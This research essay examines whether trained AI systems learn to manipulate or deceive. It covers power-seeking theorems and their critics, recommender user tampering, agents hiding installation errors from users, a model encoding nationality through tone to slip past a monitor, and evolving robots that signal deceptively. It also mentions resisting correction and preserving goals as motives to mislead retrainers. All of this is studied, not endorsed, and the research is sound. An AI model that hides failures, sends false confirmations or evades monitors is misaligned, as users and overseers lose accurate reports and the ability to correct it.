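"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also suggests that better learning algorithms are easier to retarget. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room with a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whichever items the designers reward. An algorithm that can explore the nearby rooms will stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but will leave to get the sword if someone swaps the two rewards. If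 this pattern is general, the tendencies the paper's theorem describes get stronger as agents become more capable.

Something similar could be true of manipulation. A model that can't predict how people react is unlikely to learn subtle manipulation under any reward function, while one that can might learn it under many. But developers want an assistant that takes on almost any task without deceiving anyone, so they want to be able to retarget its tasks without also retargeting its honesty. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results don't apply to decision-making that nobody can retarget. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces assistants whose honesty stays fixed when their tasks change.

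### An illustration: when is manipulation the best choice?

In an invented example, an agent can be honest with someone, which leads to one outcome, or manipulate them, which lets it steer them to any of three others. The agent's goal assigns each of the four outcomes a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Manipulation is best when one of its three outcomes has the highest value, which happens for 75 per cent of goals.

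Now suppose that every goal also subtracts 0.5 if the agent has manipulated anyone. Let m be the highest of the three values that manipulation can reach. Its probability density is 3m². Manipulation is now best only if the honest outcome is worth less than m − 0.5, and for any m above 0.5 the chance of that is m − 0.5. The share of goals that favour manipulation is therefore

∫ 3m² (m − 0.5) dm, from m = 0.5 to m = 1

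which is 17/64, or about 27 per cent. The agent has the same options as before and the values come from the same distribution, but most goals now favour honesty.

With n manipulative outcomes and a penalty of c, the share is n/(n + 1) − c + c^(n+1)/(n + 1).

| Outcomes that manipulation can reach | No penalty | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
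| 10 | 91% | 66% | 41% |
| 100 | 99% | 74% | 49% |

Extra manipulative options raise the share that favours manipulation, but never above 1 − c when honesty leads to just one outcome. A modest aversion to manipulation can outweigh quite a large advantage in options, as the penalty of 0.25 does in the second row.

The example also assumes that the agent can choose among the three outcomes. If manipulating someone leads to one of the three at random, the agent compares the average of three values with a single value. Each is equally likely to be higher, so manipulation has no advantage and is best for only 50 per cent of goals, even without a penalty.

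So the result depends on which goals are likely, which the theorems don't establish. Training might make models averse to manipulation, but it could also make them inclined towards it. On the prompts where Shapira and colleagues' reward models favoured agreement with a user's mistake, training is more likely to encourage dishonesty than to discourage it.

These percentages are shares of possible goals, not of conversations. A developer may deploy one model to millions of people. If that model has a stable goal that favours manipulation, it has the same reason to manipulate in every conversation that offers it the same choice.

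### What would help and what an agent will do

Bostrom's statement combines the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals with the claim that agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire might well be useful to him, but that he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

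*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that arguments from convergence tend to treat an agent as having one overriding goal. Agents with several goals have to compromise. For example, a very hungry person eats without restraint, while a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight.

This also applies to manipulation. An assistant that cares about accuracy as well as completed bookings could recognise that a lie would help secure a booking and still not tell it. The penalty in the illustration represents a competing concern like accuracy.

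However, much of Thorstad's paper is about a far stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. One can reject that claim and still expect manipulation. Thorstad observes that most people pursue money in ordinary ways, few rob banks, and hardly any try to rule the world, and he admits that he may sometimes bend his own scruples. Sending a false booking confirmation is more like bending a scruple than robbing a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise suggest that AI systems might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction, much as states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, though states mislead each other fairly often.

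*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. The argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and the paper questions whether existing accounts support the argument's conclusions about danger. This matters less for manipulation during training, where the objective provides a measure and one can check whether the manipulative answer gets a higher score.

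### Does counting outcomes tell us anything?

Thorstad's objections to the counting itself weaken the claim about manipulation more. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state in the theorems with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Adding a Dreamland would then be an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, which seems implausible.

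One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If many similar states can be worth no more to an agent than one, then the fact that being switched off is a single state is little evidence of whether the agent will avoid it.

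The illustration above has the same weakness. Suppose we divide the honest outcome into ten versions, which differ in how the customer pays or which seat they get, and give each its own random value. Manipulation is then best for only 3 goals in 13, or 23 per cent, even though nothing about honesty or manipulation has changed. To decide which differences between outcomes should count, we need to know what the agent cares about, but the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

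Thorstad also doubts that permutations reveal much about any particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit any. An AI system that learns values from reasonably good training data might likewise have little chance of ending up with most of the permutations counted in the theorems.

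As evidence, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why.

This shows that the model understands that the plan is wrong, but it may still not be motivated to avoid it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) answers a similar objection by arguing that a system may know what people want and still search for whatever scores highest on its objective. Thorstad's point is stronger for disasters than for everyday manipulation, because developers would notice a system that proposed mass tumours and train it differently. A false booking confirmation gets a thumbs up, so the training signal can hide the problem. Williams and colleagues'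 model learned to lie this way despite its earlier safety training.

So Thorstad's argument undermines the idea that an arbitrary goal would probably lead to manipulation. It doesn't show that training on human approval leads to honesty, because approval isn't a randomly chosen goal. Approval can favour particular lies for reasons unrelated to the number of possible outcomes.

### How strong is the bias for random goals?

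Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has random desires, and asks what she would do. Sia assigns a value to each way the world could turn out. Before we know anything about her, we expect the same value for every possible world, and we think her actual value is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. Learning how much she values one world doesn't help us predict how much she values another.

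Gallow proves that, on these assumptions, in any one-off decision Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever A and B are. If she has to choose once between honesty and manipulation, and nothing she chooses afterwards affects the result, she is equally likely to prefer either.

The 75 per cent in the illustration is consistent with this, because the agent there makes a further choice after manipulating someone. Gallow agrees that random desires produce a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. He imagines a game in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

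But this bias differs from a desire for safety. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. Gallow argues that, other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing might lead to more choices. For manipulation, this suggests that the risk of being found out wouldn't necessarily deter an agent with random goals if a successful lie gave it many more choices.

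Gallow finds two other biases. The first is that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, although this has no effect when she has only two options. In an example with three options, her chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. It isn't clear whether this bias makes manipulation more or less likely. Controlling what someone believes could make their behaviour more predictable, but the manipulator also risks being caught.

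The other bias is towards keeping the agent's current desires, which could give it a reason to mislead people who might retrain it. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because giving up a goal doesn't in itself count as failing to take the means to it. If that is right, rationality alone doesn't give agents this motive for deceiving developers. An agent could still deceive them to finish its current task, or because training had rewarded deception.

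Gallow's main warning is that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. This is a strong objection to the prediction that an agent will carry out one specific plan, such as exterminating humanity. It is a weaker objection to a prediction of manipulation, because manipulation is a broad category. There may be hundreds of ways to mislead a customer about a failed booking, and each could be unlikely even if the chance of some form of manipulation is substantial. But there may also be hundreds of honest replies, so Thorstad's problem about how to count them applies here too.

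Some people reply to Gallow that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent, so it would be more willing to seek it. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. For a language model, a false sentence takes about as much effort to write as a true one. The remaining drawbacks of lying are the consequences of being caught and whatever value the model places on honesty, but if its goals are random, we can't assume it values honesty.

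### When convergence predicts behaviour

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent's goals are random, meaning that they could be almost anything except indifference to everything, and they don't favour any outcome in advance. He then compares situations by the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about in each.

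If one situation allows everything that another allows and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. An all-purpose resource such as money might come close to extending possibilities in this way. So might free information, which can't reduce what an agent can do because the agent can always ignore it.

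This result gives more support to the claim that agents would seek the ability to manipulate people than to the claim that they would use it. An agent that can persuade someone honestly or manipulate them has every option that a purely honest persuader has, plus some others. If the agent gives up nothing by learning how people work, almost any goal gives it some reason to learn. But deceiving someone rules out persuading them honestly and may lose their future trust. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one situation rarely includes everything that another offers.

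He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Here is a version of his proof in which a customer chooses between four flights. One assistant can talk the customer out of any single flight, which leaves the other three equally likely. A second assistant can raise the chance of any single flight to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. If a goal is satisfied by every flight except one, the first assistant can achieve it for certain and the second with probability 5/6. If a goal requires one particular flight, the first succeeds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. Neither assistant has more power for every goal, so predicting which kind of influence an agent would prefer requires knowing something about its goals.

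Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for nearly any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where many compete, none can get close to absolute power, and seeking it is risky.

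In world affairs, today's assistants are in the second kind of world. But within a single chat, an assistant can have almost complete control over what a person believes. The customer in the booking example has no reason to doubt a confirmation. If the assistant's only goal is a high rating at the end of the chat, it can get close to the best available outcome with one false sentence. The prediction is much less secure for an assistant whose goal is to book the flight, because lying to the customer doesn't book it.

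Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. If that dislike can be strong enough, no aim is certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to like power as to dislike it, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. In the illustration, for example, if half of all goals subtract 0.5 for manipulation and the other half add 0.5, manipulation is still best for 62.5 per cent of goals, down from 75 per cent. The 27 per cent figure requires aversion to be the norm, and in AI systems that would have to come from training.

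### Turner's doubts about optimal policies

In his 2022 dissertation, Turner drew strong conclusions from the theorems. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. He also wrote that an agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with human ones.

Soon afterwards he questioned one step in the argument. He argued that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a model that tries to maximise its reward, a point Turner and Tadepalli cite in a footnote to their paper on retargeting. Reward changes the network during training and affects how it behaves in new situations, but the network may end up pursuing something else, or nothing in particular.

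Turner later went further, relaying another researcher's objection that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. An optimal human, for example, would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. The researcher added that the goals agents learn might look very different from the space of possible reward functions. Neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for outcomes. Training on almost any reward function could then succeed without producing the convergent aims.

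At the time, Turner defended studying optimal policies as a simplified problem worth solving first. He argued that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, and that a reasonably clever agent could work that out. He has since written that the critic was right and that failing to listen was a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that plan with an internal goal, but no longer thinks they should be read as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

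This weakens the argument that optimisers converge on manipulation as much as it weakens the argument that they converge on seizing power. Even if most reward functions had optimal policies that manipulate people, a trained model might be far from optimal, and might have learned habits of honesty that no optimal policy would have. The theorems are still relevant to models that plan towards goals. Researchers can look for that kind of planning in models' behaviour, and some have begun to measure how often models pursue convergent aims such as avoiding shutdown.

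Training can also produce manipulation by reinforcing a lie that earned a reward, even if the model's policy isn't optimal and the model doesn't seek power or have any other goal. The distribution of possible goals matters much less here than whether the score depends on what people believe and whether anyone checks those beliefs before the model is rewarded.

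## Which training set-ups reward influence over people

Even a system that only labels images can have an incentive to mislead the people who run it. Armstrong's argument about powerful algorithms is based on such an example. Programmers train an image classifier on ten datasets, and the objective is its average error rate. As a precaution, if the error on one dataset suddenly doubles, they run the classifier on that dataset alone until the error comes down. Nine datasets have an error of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.15, so the average is 0.465. If the error on the tenth doubles to 0.3, the average briefly rises to 0.48. Then the programmers set the nine hard datasets aside, and the average falls to 0.3.

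The programmers made the classifier's task easier because of a fault it didn't need to have. This counts as manipulation in the sense used here, because a false impression changed what they did. The classifier may nonetheless contain no representation of programmers.

Armstrong says that an algorithm will manipulate only if it gains from doing so and can explore situations in which it manipulates and gains. Training that scores each run separately would not favour the fault, because the fault worsens the current run by 0.015 and the improvement of 0.165 comes only later. Armstrong therefore adds an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the classifier's hyperparameters (settings that control how it learns) and scores them by the error rate from day to day. Because this loop counts the later improvement, it will keep any settings that happen to produce the fault.

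One reader of Armstrong's post asked whether such outer loops are common enough to support a claim about almost every powerful algorithm. Armstrong conceded that they are not, and that an algorithm that really treats each run separately is much harder to make manipulative. But he added that developers have to make sure no outer loop is at work. Another reader saw no strong reason why manipulative strategies should be much easier or harder to find than others. If that is right, the two requirements have to be checked for each training set-up.

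### Learning about people and steering them

Theorists call a prediction *performative* if making it changes the outcome. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that bring it down. A system that makes performative predictions can reduce its error either by learning more about people as they are or by steering them into being easier to predict.

Let L(θ, φ) be the average error of predictor φ on the population that results from using predictor θ. Learning means finding the φ with the lowest error while θ stays fixed. Steering means choosing θ for the population it will produce. A developer who repeatedly deploys a predictor, collects fresh data and retrains is only learning at each step, although the population may change as a side effect. Minimising L(θ, θ) directly rewards both learning and steering.

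*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether an outer loop makes a learning program influence what it is meant to predict. In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. It is scored on squared error, so zero is the best prediction for each number in any single round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number otherwise has variance σ² and the second has variance 1, a program that predicts zero for both has an average total error of σ² + 1. A program that always predicts zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second has an average total error of about 1.25, so steering lowers the average error when σ² is above 0.25.

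Learners trained with ordinary gradient-based methods did not exploit this opportunity. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a form of evolutionary search that regularly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to steer, although the objective had not changed.

In a second test, which used reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round but raised it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating averaged 0 points per round, and always defecting averaged −0.5. The researchers scored the agent on the current round only, so it should have learned to defect. It did with a basic learning algorithm, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate.

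This happened even when the outer loop compared the agents after every round. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already collecting the benefit and looks better in the comparison. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes went wrong in a similar way without any outer loop, and in three runs out of five the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If the agent's previous choices were evenly mixed, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. The algorithm then estimates a higher reward for cooperating, even if it ignores future rewards.

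So a developer can set the horizon to one step and still get a system that acts as if later rewards counted. This strengthens Armstrong's answer to the first objection, although neither test involves people.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained to predict which articles users would click. In the simulation, seeing an article at the top of the page makes users more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see use the service less. Adding population-based training made accuracy improve faster, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed more quickly. Among systems of equal accuracy, population-based training was associated with more drift above about 60 per cent accuracy and less drift below it. This fits the idea that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence, but the researchers built that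 influence into the simulation.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any influence the first one had. This reduced steering to nearly the normal level in the first two tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

Some incentives can be identified before anyone trains a system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for them in *Agent Incentives* using *causal influence diagrams*, which have one node for the system's decision, one or more for its score, and others for other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects.

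A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can affect its score through that variable. Suppose a recommender following a best policy shows a viewer the same posts, but the viewer has the opinions that some different posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks for every best policy, the recommender has an incentive to control the viewer's opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

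Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew the diagram for a media recommender that learns from clicks. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records of both students, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a node for opinions, which the recommender can't observe. What people read can change their opinions, so the diagram has a path from recommendations through opinions to later clicks and reward.

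They call this kind of change *user tampering*. A system can learn it if changing opinions would raise its expected reward. A system exploits it if some of its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

A diagram can rule out an incentive by showing that there is no path, but when there is a path, it doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether it favours harmful influence. Tutoring software scored on exam results, for example, has the same kind of path through its pupils' beliefs.

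Based on the diagram, Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Changing the real user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that it is hard to build a detailed enough model and keep it up to date. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a recommender that relies on the old model will keep showing them too little political content. Updating the model from the person's recent clicks would again let the recommender increase its reward by changing their opinions.

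### Simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Each article from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75 per cent. The researchers based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarised.

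With left-wing users, the recommender, trained by Q-learning, spent roughly the first quarter learning what they liked, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. Showing a right-wing article to a strongly left-wing user loses an expected 0.3 clicks, but if the chance of a click on left-wing articles reaches the limit, every later one brings an extra 0.35. The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked.

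A much cruder policy earned a similar reward. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing tampering even though other policies scored about as well. The result also suggests that the incentive to tamper was weak, and that a developer could have prevented tampering with little loss of reward. They chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, so the simulation is good evidence about what the objective rewards but weaker evidence that the algorithms used in industry would learn to tamper.

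*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared long and short horizons directly. The simulated users' preferences moved towards whatever they expected to be shown. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. Reinforcement learning over a long horizon drove users into one small region of possible preferences. A recommender that considered only the next choice pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

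The long-horizon system achieved more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71. Carroll and colleagues also scored the same recommendations by the preferences users had at the start, and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. By users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system provided almost nothing of value, scoring −0.08 against 1.99 for the short-sighted system. By the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, it scored −1.09 against 2.01.

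Adding both measures to the long-horizon objective raised them to 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, a noticeable loss for a company that depends on engagement. The method still worked when the system had to estimate users' preferences from their past choices. But the researchers chose a set-up in which the incentive to shift preferences would lead a system trained with reinforcement learning to do so, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. Audits of real recommenders are needed to find out which ones are.

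### Judges who see only part of what happened

A system trained on ratings can increase its reward just by changing what the rater believes about its work, whereas a recommender has to change what people do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Paul Christiano for the concern that agents may learn to seem good without being good.

Honesty gets the top score only if the judge never rates a convincing fake above honest work. Otherwise, a policy that produced the fake in those cases and behaved honestly in all others would score higher overall. This argument supports only the incentive reading.

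Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, make the argument precise for judges who see only part of what happened. Let J be the average true value of what a policy does, and let J_obs be its average apparent value, given what the judge sees and believes. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overrates the results and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underrates them. Then

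J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest J_obs, then the favoured policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best one. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher. Either the judge overrates it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or the judge underrates it less, which they call *overjustification* because the policy has given up some real value to make a better impression. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

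In one example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 to the user, no attempt 0, a failure reported in the log −1, and a hidden failure −1.2. If the user thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability q, and otherwise no attempt, its expected value is −1.2q. This is higher than the −1 for a reported failure whenever q is below about 0.83. So even a user who thinks there is an 80% chance that a silent log hides a failure will prefer it to a reported failure, which rewards the agent for hiding its errors.

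Suspicion can also do harm. In another example from the same paper, a silent log usually means the installation succeeded, but a sceptical user assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read. In small simulations of both examples, the trained agent switched strategy almost exactly where the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the training procedure to account for what the user could see and believe. Standard training found the best policy in none of four test cases, while the corrected version found it in three. The correction requires a model of the user's beliefs. Even with a perfect model, if two outcomes look identical to the user, the ratings may not show which one the user would prefer.

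The same problem can arise when people choose between plans. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong imagines an AI that designs a bad future to look irresistible to us. He then points out that, if such futures are possible, a thorough enough search for the most attractive future may find one by accident, even if nobody designed it to deceive. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is good, and one in a million is bad but looks better than any good plan. A search through 10,000 plans will probably find about ten good ones, and has only a 1 per cent chance of including a deceptive one. A search through ten million will include about ten deceptive plans, and one of them will look best.

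Armstrong therefore recommends constrained or less thorough searches. His argument assumes that some bad plans look better than every good one. This is most plausible when improving what the judge checks means sacrificing something the judge doesn't check.

### Shorter horizons and approval in advance

Developers can remove some of these incentives by changing how they give rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a recommender can learn to polarise someone now to get clicks later. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing what happens.

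Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that this training method removes any incentive to control later states or rewards. The system can still make long plans, but only the kinds that the overseer expects to work. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing from polarising users unless its overseer approved of it.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With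 MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

The monitor seems to have contributed little to this secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can find a two-step trick than that it teaches models to evade a monitor.

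The benefit depends on not basing approval on outcomes. When the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, the coded nationality came back. Choosing between trained models by how long users stay subscribed might also restore long-term incentives, much as the outer loops did for Krueger and colleagues' agents.

MONA doesn't remove the incentive to influence the overseer within a single step, which is why Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy. It wouldn't stop the booking assistant from lying either, because one false message is enough to earn the thumbs up. They mention a proposal to show raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. This would help with the booking assistant, because a customer who saw themselves turned away at the airport would not press thumbs up. But it makes the reward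 depend on outcomes again, which can encourage manipulation over several steps. For future systems that people can't follow, Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval in advance, combined with better ways to catch bad single steps.

MONA also limits performance. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo made a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

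### Listeners who know what to expect

People can partly protect themselves if they know what a speaker is trying to achieve. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies the best case, in which a perfectly rational listener knows exactly how the speaker selects information.

In the main example in "Bayesian Persuasion", a judge wants to reach the right verdict and a prosecutor wants a conviction. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result truthfully. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, which is 60 per cent of all defendants. Half of that group is guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

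So the prosecutor raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent, although the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The judge convicts all the guilty (30 per cent of defendants) and acquits four in seven of the innocent (40 per cent of defendants), and so is still right 70 per cent of the time. This leaves the judge no worse off, but it harms the other 30 per cent of defendants, who are innocent and convicted.

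The judge's protection is quite general. Anyone can ignore a message and act as they would have without it, so a listener who knows how messages are produced and reasons correctly will act on one only when that is at least as good for them on average. This is true even if the speaker lies, as long as the listener knows how often. Suppose the booking tool fails one time in ten and the assistant always confirms the flight. A customer who knows this will treat the confirmation as 90 per cent reliable and ring the airline if the trip is important. The customer is no worse off than with no message, but worse off than with an honest assistant.

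A judge's knowledge of the system also protects the training signal. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between true and apparent value disappears if the judge knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly about what the system is likely to have done, though they call this case unrealistic.

Real users rarely meet these conditions. Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as applying to people who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. The judge in the example knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, agrees with the prosecutor about how common guilt is, and always gets a truthful report. Someone using an AI assistant usually doesn't know how often the assistant's tools fail or what it does when they fail, and nothing forces the assistant to report a failure. Retraining can also change the assistant's policy, so what people learned about one version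 may be wrong for the next.

Some people can more easily tell whether a flight confirmation is true. A professional rater with access to the tool's log can see what happened, and someone who books flights every week will eventually learn how reliable the confirmations are. The developer is in the best position because it can check thousands of confirmations against the airline's records.

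## Evolution, self-play and games

Listeners who don't know a speaker's policy have to learn it from experience. Researchers have studied this in evolving robots, negotiating software and board games. In these experiments, speakers compete with their listeners and know things the listeners don't. Deception appeared in several of them, although nobody had programmed it.

### Robots that compete for food

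Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots that search an arena in groups of ten. The arena contains food and poison, which look the same from a distance. A robot gains a point for each moment it spends at the food and loses one for each moment at the poison. Each robot can also switch on a blue light that the others can see. Only eight robots fit around the food, so a robot that attracts others there may be pushed away.

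Each robot's policy is a neural network with just 30 connections, which start at random. In each generation, evolutionary search picks 200 of the 1,000 robots and recombines and mutates their genomes to make the next 1,000. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment 20 times each, for 500 generations per run. The versions differed in whether group members were genetically identical or unrelated, and in whether the researchers selected the best individuals or the best groups.

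In three versions, the robots evolved useful signals and collected more points than robots whose lights didn't work. In the other version, where unrelated robots were selected as individuals, robots tended to shine their lights when they were far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, other robots still moved towards the light, and groups did worse than they would have without lights.

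Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. At first the robots flash at random, but those that find food stay there, so the area around the food is brighter. Robots that approach blue light therefore do well. Once most robots approach it, a robot can reduce the crowd at the food by shining its light somewhere else. This fits the biological account of deception that Kenton and colleagues use, because the other robots' response benefits the sender and would make sense if the light meant food. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if listeners were slowly adapting.

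Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how much information such lights gave about the direction of the food, on an index from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They again used unrelated robots selected as individuals, in 20 runs of 500 generations. The index rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, as robots learned to find food, and then fell sharply over the next 30 generations. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time they were there.

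The information in the lights never fell to zero. As the lights became less informative, other robots followed them less, so a robot lost less by lighting up near food. Selection against lighting up there therefore weakened, and the population settled into a mixture of robots that concealed the food's location and robots that revealed it.

A network with about 30 connections is too small to plan to mislead anyone. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, takes the robot experiments as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour may emerge at low levels of complexity. For the discovery reading, this means the search alone can find deception, even if the resulting policy can't search.

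The same method also produces honest signals. Floreano and colleagues put identical robots together and selected the best groups. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and attracted the others. In the other 8, they lit up near the poison, and the others usually treated the light as a warning and stayed away. Mitri, Floreano and Keller later tested five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each, and always selected the best individuals (*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*). As relatedness rose, signals became more reliable (a correlation of 0.58) and the robots found food more successfully. Relatedness made no significant difference to the success of robots that couldn't see the blue signals, so the improvement seems to have come from signalling.

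This second experiment used the same search procedure and scoring method for each robot throughout, but varied how likely a signal was to help a copy of the robot that sent it. A review, *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, likewise links a swarm's performance to how closely each robot's interest matches the group's. An AI assistant has no relatives, but its developers can choose how much its score depends on the customer's success.

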